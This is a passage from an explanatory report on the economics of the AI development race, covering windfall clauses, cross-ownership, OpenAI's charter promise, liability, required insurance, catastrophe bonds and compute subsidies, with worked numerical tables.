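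Meta set up its own groups for state elections and had committed about $65 million by early 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

The best-known investors in "Little Tech" and the president of one of the largest AI companies paid for the same campaign. Both would benefit if fewer states wrote their own rules. Their interests also overlap because Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI.

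The size of a donation is a poor measure of how much a company has at stake. Anthropic's $20 million was about 0.1% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, far less than a serious delay to a new model could cost it. Donations didn't reliably produce results either. After the November elections, the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well. Hashim and colleagues report that it expects far higher spending on AI in the 2028 elections.

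## Would dividing the gains or losses differently weaken the incentive to race?

Safety laws set requirements for developers but mostly leave their reasons to race unchanged. Other proposals would change the stakes, either by dividing the winner's gains or by making developers pay for more of the harm they cause.

### Giving away part of the winnings

Under a windfall clause, a developer promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed this mainly to spread the benefits of AI, for example to people who lose their jobs to automation. The promise would work like an income tax, with brackets that depend on the value of everything the world produces in a year:

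| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would give away $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Signing would still be cheap for most firms, because few expect to earn that much. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the promise would have a present cost of about $650 million for a firm with a 1% chance of earning that much every year from 2060. They think American company directors could legally sign, because courts judge a gift by its expected cost at the time of the promise.

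These brackets would do little to slow a race. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a firm would give away nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit, and only 1% of profit between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. If Alphabet repeated its third-quarter operating profit for four quarters, it would earn $162 billion and owe about $0.4 billion.

A larger share would matter more, and so would who receives it. In the earlier rule, a firm takes a risky shortcut when *q* × *G* is greater than *p* × *V*. Suppose two firms compete for a $100 billion prize and the winner has to give away half. If the money goes to charity, the winner keeps $50 billion and the loser gets nothing, so the prize adds $50 billion to *G* instead of $100 billion. If the money goes to the loser, both end up with $50 billion and the prize adds nothing to *G*. With the same *q* and *p* as before, the three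 imaginary firms would compare these amounts:

| Firm | *p* × *V* | *q* × *G*, winner keeps everything | *q* × *G*, half to charity | *q* × *G*, half to the loser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startup | $5 million | $2 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| Incumbent, existing business safe from rivals | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| Incumbent that would lose $1 trillion if overtaken | $2 billion | $22 billion | $21 billion | $20 billion |

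Giving to charity restrains only the safe incumbent, while paying the loser also restrains the startup. Neither does much to restrain the threatened incumbent, which mainly fears losing existing business. Even with half the prize guaranteed, it would stop racing only if someone also promised it $900 billion in compensation for being overtaken, nine times the value of the prize.

A promise to give half of the $100 billion prize to charity costs a firm less if it is unlikely to win. A firm with a 1% chance would give up $0.5 billion on average, while a leader with a 60% chance would give up $30 billion. If both made the promise and the money went to the losers instead, the weaker firm would expect to profit. But the weaker firm's promise achieves little by itself, because the leader could still win and keep the whole prize.

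### When a windfall clause makes the race safer

Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. Every firm pledges a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, *d*, measures how little the firms value the causes that receive the money. At *d* = 0 a donated dollar is worth as much to them as a dollar of profit, and at *d* = 1 it is worth nothing. The clause reduces enmity from *e* to

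*e* × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × *d*).

For the earlier leader, 0.2 ahead of a runner-up with an enmity of 0.9, a clause with *d* at 0.2 would have these results:

| Share pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 81% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best by pledging 81% of the prize, just enough to make complete safety possible. Without the clause, it would face a 78% chance of a disaster that left it with no prize. The runner-up gains because it no longer loses everything when its rival wins.

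The benefit depends on the firms caring about the causes. In this example, the leader is better off without any clause once *d* exceeds 0.82. If *d* were 1, any pledge short of the whole prize would leave enmity at 0.9, because the clause would reduce the value of winning and the value of avoiding a disaster by the same proportion, since the prize is all that these firms have to lose. An incumbent with a separate business is different, because a pledge to charity reduces what it could win but not what it already owns.

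A leader that is already completely safe also has no reason to sign. If it is 0.4 ahead and the runner-up's enmity is 0.3, pledging half the prize with *d* at 0.2 would reduce the leader's payoff from 1 to 0.9 and raise the runner-up's from 0.7 to 0.75. Any clause that benefits the leader also benefits the losers, but a clause can benefit the losers without benefiting the leader.

Firms can also sign a pledge before they know who will lead. If capability matters twice as much as precautions (μ = 2) and enmity is 0.5, two firms would both expect to gain by pledging the entire prize as long as *d* was below about 0.42. With five firms the limit rises to about 0.67, because more competitors make the race more dangerous and the firms therefore have more to gain from making it safe.

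Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed. This protects a signatory from giving up money while its rivals keep theirs, but it lets one holdout block the arrangement. The clause also depends on the winner paying. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and a firm with the most powerful AI in the world might be able to obstruct the courts. A tax would be harder to refuse, but it needs a political majority and would usually benefit only the country that collected it.

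No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. Its 2025 restructuring gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company instead, so the nonprofit now benefits from ordinary success as well as a windfall, but other shareholders' gains are no longer capped.

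### Owning part of a rival

Shared ownership also lets a loser benefit from a rival's success. Suppose each of two firms has a right to 10% of the other's winnings. The winner of a $100 billion prize keeps $90 billion and the loser gets $10 billion, so winning is worth only $80 billion more than losing. If each had a right to half, as in a merger of equals, the difference would disappear.

Court filings in early 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. If Anthropic gained $1 trillion in value by overtaking Google, a stake that size would gain $140 billion. Anthropic has issued many shares since, so Google's percentage has probably fallen. The stake reduces Google's loss if Anthropic wins, but it gives Anthropic no share of the gains if Google wins.

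A full merger would be hard to negotiate if both firms were optimistic about winning. If each thinks it has a 60% chance, each will want 60% of the merged company. Competition authorities could also try to block the deal, and customers would have reason to object, since they would have one fewer supplier to choose from.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead. It said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be the rival having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

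A leader that believed this promise could slow down without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But the promise doesn't give OpenAI a share of the leader's profits, so *G* stays the same unless the two companies negotiate a share. OpenAI was a nonprofit without a commercial product when it wrote the charter, but it now has investors who would have good reason to resist keeping the promise.

The wording also leaves plenty of room for disagreement. OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and whether it was ahead. If both companies expected to succeed within two years, each could argue that the other should stop.

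As Euronews (2026) noted, Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*, which set out the ideas that guide OpenAI's work. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with others, including "other AGI efforts", to solve serious problems before going further. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later, in late June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise.

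OpenAI has not publicly named a rival that meets the condition. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards but defended commercial competition as a source of progress and a safeguard against concentrated power. That position is more consistent with common rules than with conceding the race to a competitor.

### Making a developer pay before the accident

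Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm to outsiders as well as bear its own losses. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that liability adjusts automatically to the size of the risk and lets developers choose the cheapest effective safeguards. Developers and their customers can agree in advance on who pays for an accident, but bystanders can't, so they need the law's protection most.

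Required insurance can give a firm a reason to take precautions even when its assets are too small for liability to deter it, because the firm has to pay the premium before anything goes wrong. The developer in the earlier example, with $200 million in assets, saved money by skipping a $20 million precaution that would have removed a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. If the law required full insurance, a fair premium would be $100 million without the precaution and nothing with it, so taking the precaution would save the firm $80 million after its cost.

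But the insurer has to be able to check whether the firm takes the precaution. If it charged every developer the same premium, the firm would have even less reason to be careful, because the insurer would now bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. A small policy wouldn't work either. With $500 million of cover, the precaution would reduce the premium by $5 million and the firm's own expected loss by $2 million, which isn't enough to justify spending $20 million. The cover would have to be at least $1.8 billion.

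A premium that high might also drive a startup out of business. This is good if the startup can't operate safely, as with the worst Texas oil drillers, but bad if the insurer has overestimated the danger. Insurers have little basis for an accurate estimate, since AI has no long record of catastrophic losses.

### When the loss is too large to insure

Insurers can pay for house fires because only a few of the houses they cover burn each year, but an AI catastrophe could produce claims from millions of people at once. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts and counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Trout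 thought commercial insurers could cover roughly $20 billion. A $100 billion loss is five times that amount, and the imaginary $10 trillion disaster is 500 times that amount.

Investors could provide some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive high interest from the developer, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. Developers with better independent safety ratings would pay less interest.

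If five large developers each paid $10 million a year and investors demanded returns of 10% to 14%, the fund would hold about $350 million to $500 million. According to the proposal, it could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The initial payments are probably too small to change how the leading developers behave, since even double the payment, $20 million, would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The bonds would lose money just when AI shares were falling, which makes them less attractive to investors than hurricane bonds.

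The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem. The blogger aashishreddy explains that under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators must buy the maximum available private insurance, and all of them must contribute if one reactor has a major accident. The Act provides roughly $16 billion for an accident, but it also limits what the industry has to pay. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. Government money would help victims, but unless developers paid for the protection, it would also spare them part of the cost of their risks.

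### An insurer owned by developers

Trout prefers that a single specialized insurer cover catastrophic risks at a few large developers. Ideally, it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He doesn't expect such an insurer to form without a law requiring insurance. The law should prohibit developers from relying on pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer with a captive would be checking itself.

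Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout co-wrote, describes a historical example of a mutual, the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It spread knowledge about preventing fires, improved firefighters' equipment and encouraged people to build with brick. But its members didn't gain by building faster than their neighbors, as AI developers might.

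Suppose five developers form a mutual insurer that splits all losses equally, and one of them causes $10 billion in harm. That developer pays only $2 billion, so it has less reason to be careful than if it paid the full amount. Its four rivals pay the other $8 billion, which gives them a strong reason to inspect it, charge it more or refuse to insure it. The mutual therefore needs good inspectors and premiums that depend on each member's safety, or it will make its members less careful.

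If the law required insurance and the leading developers owned the only insurer, they could keep a challenger out of the market by refusing to insure it without safeguards it couldn't afford. To limit this danger, lawmakers could require the insurer to accept any developer that met published standards, and let an independent body hear appeals.

The public and careful developers would gain most from required insurance. Startups would object to the premiums, while Google might object to paying for accidents at poorer rivals. The frontier-model laws in force in California, New York and the EU don't require developers to buy insurance.

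### Cheaper computing power

Governments or cloud companies could also change the cost of competing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that buy computing power and divide it between capability and safety. A more capable system may be harder to make safe, and the effect of computing prices depends on how much harder.

When computing power gets cheaper, identical firms use more of it for both safety and capability. Suppose each improves with the square root of the computing power it gets, and a firm starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. If safety gets much harder to achieve as capability rises (θ = 2 in the model), doubling the computing power for both would lower that chance to 86%. If the difficulty rises more slowly (θ = 0.5), the chance would increase to 91%. Cheaper computing power therefore makes the race safer only if the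 extra safety work outweighs the danger added by greater capability.

A subsidy for one firm also changes the race. Jensen and colleagues compare a stronger firm with a weaker one, which may be large or small but gets less capability from the same computing power. If safety isn't much harder for more capable models and both firms can cause a disaster, helping the weaker firm is better, because helping the stronger one would widen the gap and push the weaker one to cut corners on safety. If safety becomes much harder as capability rises, helping the stronger firm is better, because helping the weaker one would narrow the gap and increase the pressure on both. When the problem is severe enough, the best policy is to subsidize neither.

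A subsidy large enough to put one firm far ahead can make a disaster very unlikely, because the firm no longer needs to cut safety to win. The other firms would object, and so would anyone worried about monopoly. A small subsidy to the same firm might instead make the race more dangerous.

Subsidizing the more careful firm doesn't always help. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy helps when that firm thinks safety is much harder than its rival does. If their beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy may backfire, because the less worried rival could respond by cutting its own safety work. These results come from computer calculations for many combinations of assumptions, not from a general proof, and the model doesn't let firms enter or leave the race.

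A government could pay only for safety work, but a firm might then spend less of its own money on safety. If a firm uses 5 of its 100 units of computing power for safety and receives another 5 for safety, it can switch its original 5 to capability and be no safer than before. If it received 20 units instead, and someone checked that it used them for safety, its safety work would rise to at least 20 units.

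The largest subsidies so far have had commercial aims. Microsoft supplied computing power to OpenAI as part of their partnership, and Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence will help that company buy far more computing power. If Safe Superintelligence is close behind the leaders and safety becomes much harder as models improve, the investment could make the race more dangerous even if the company is unusually careful.
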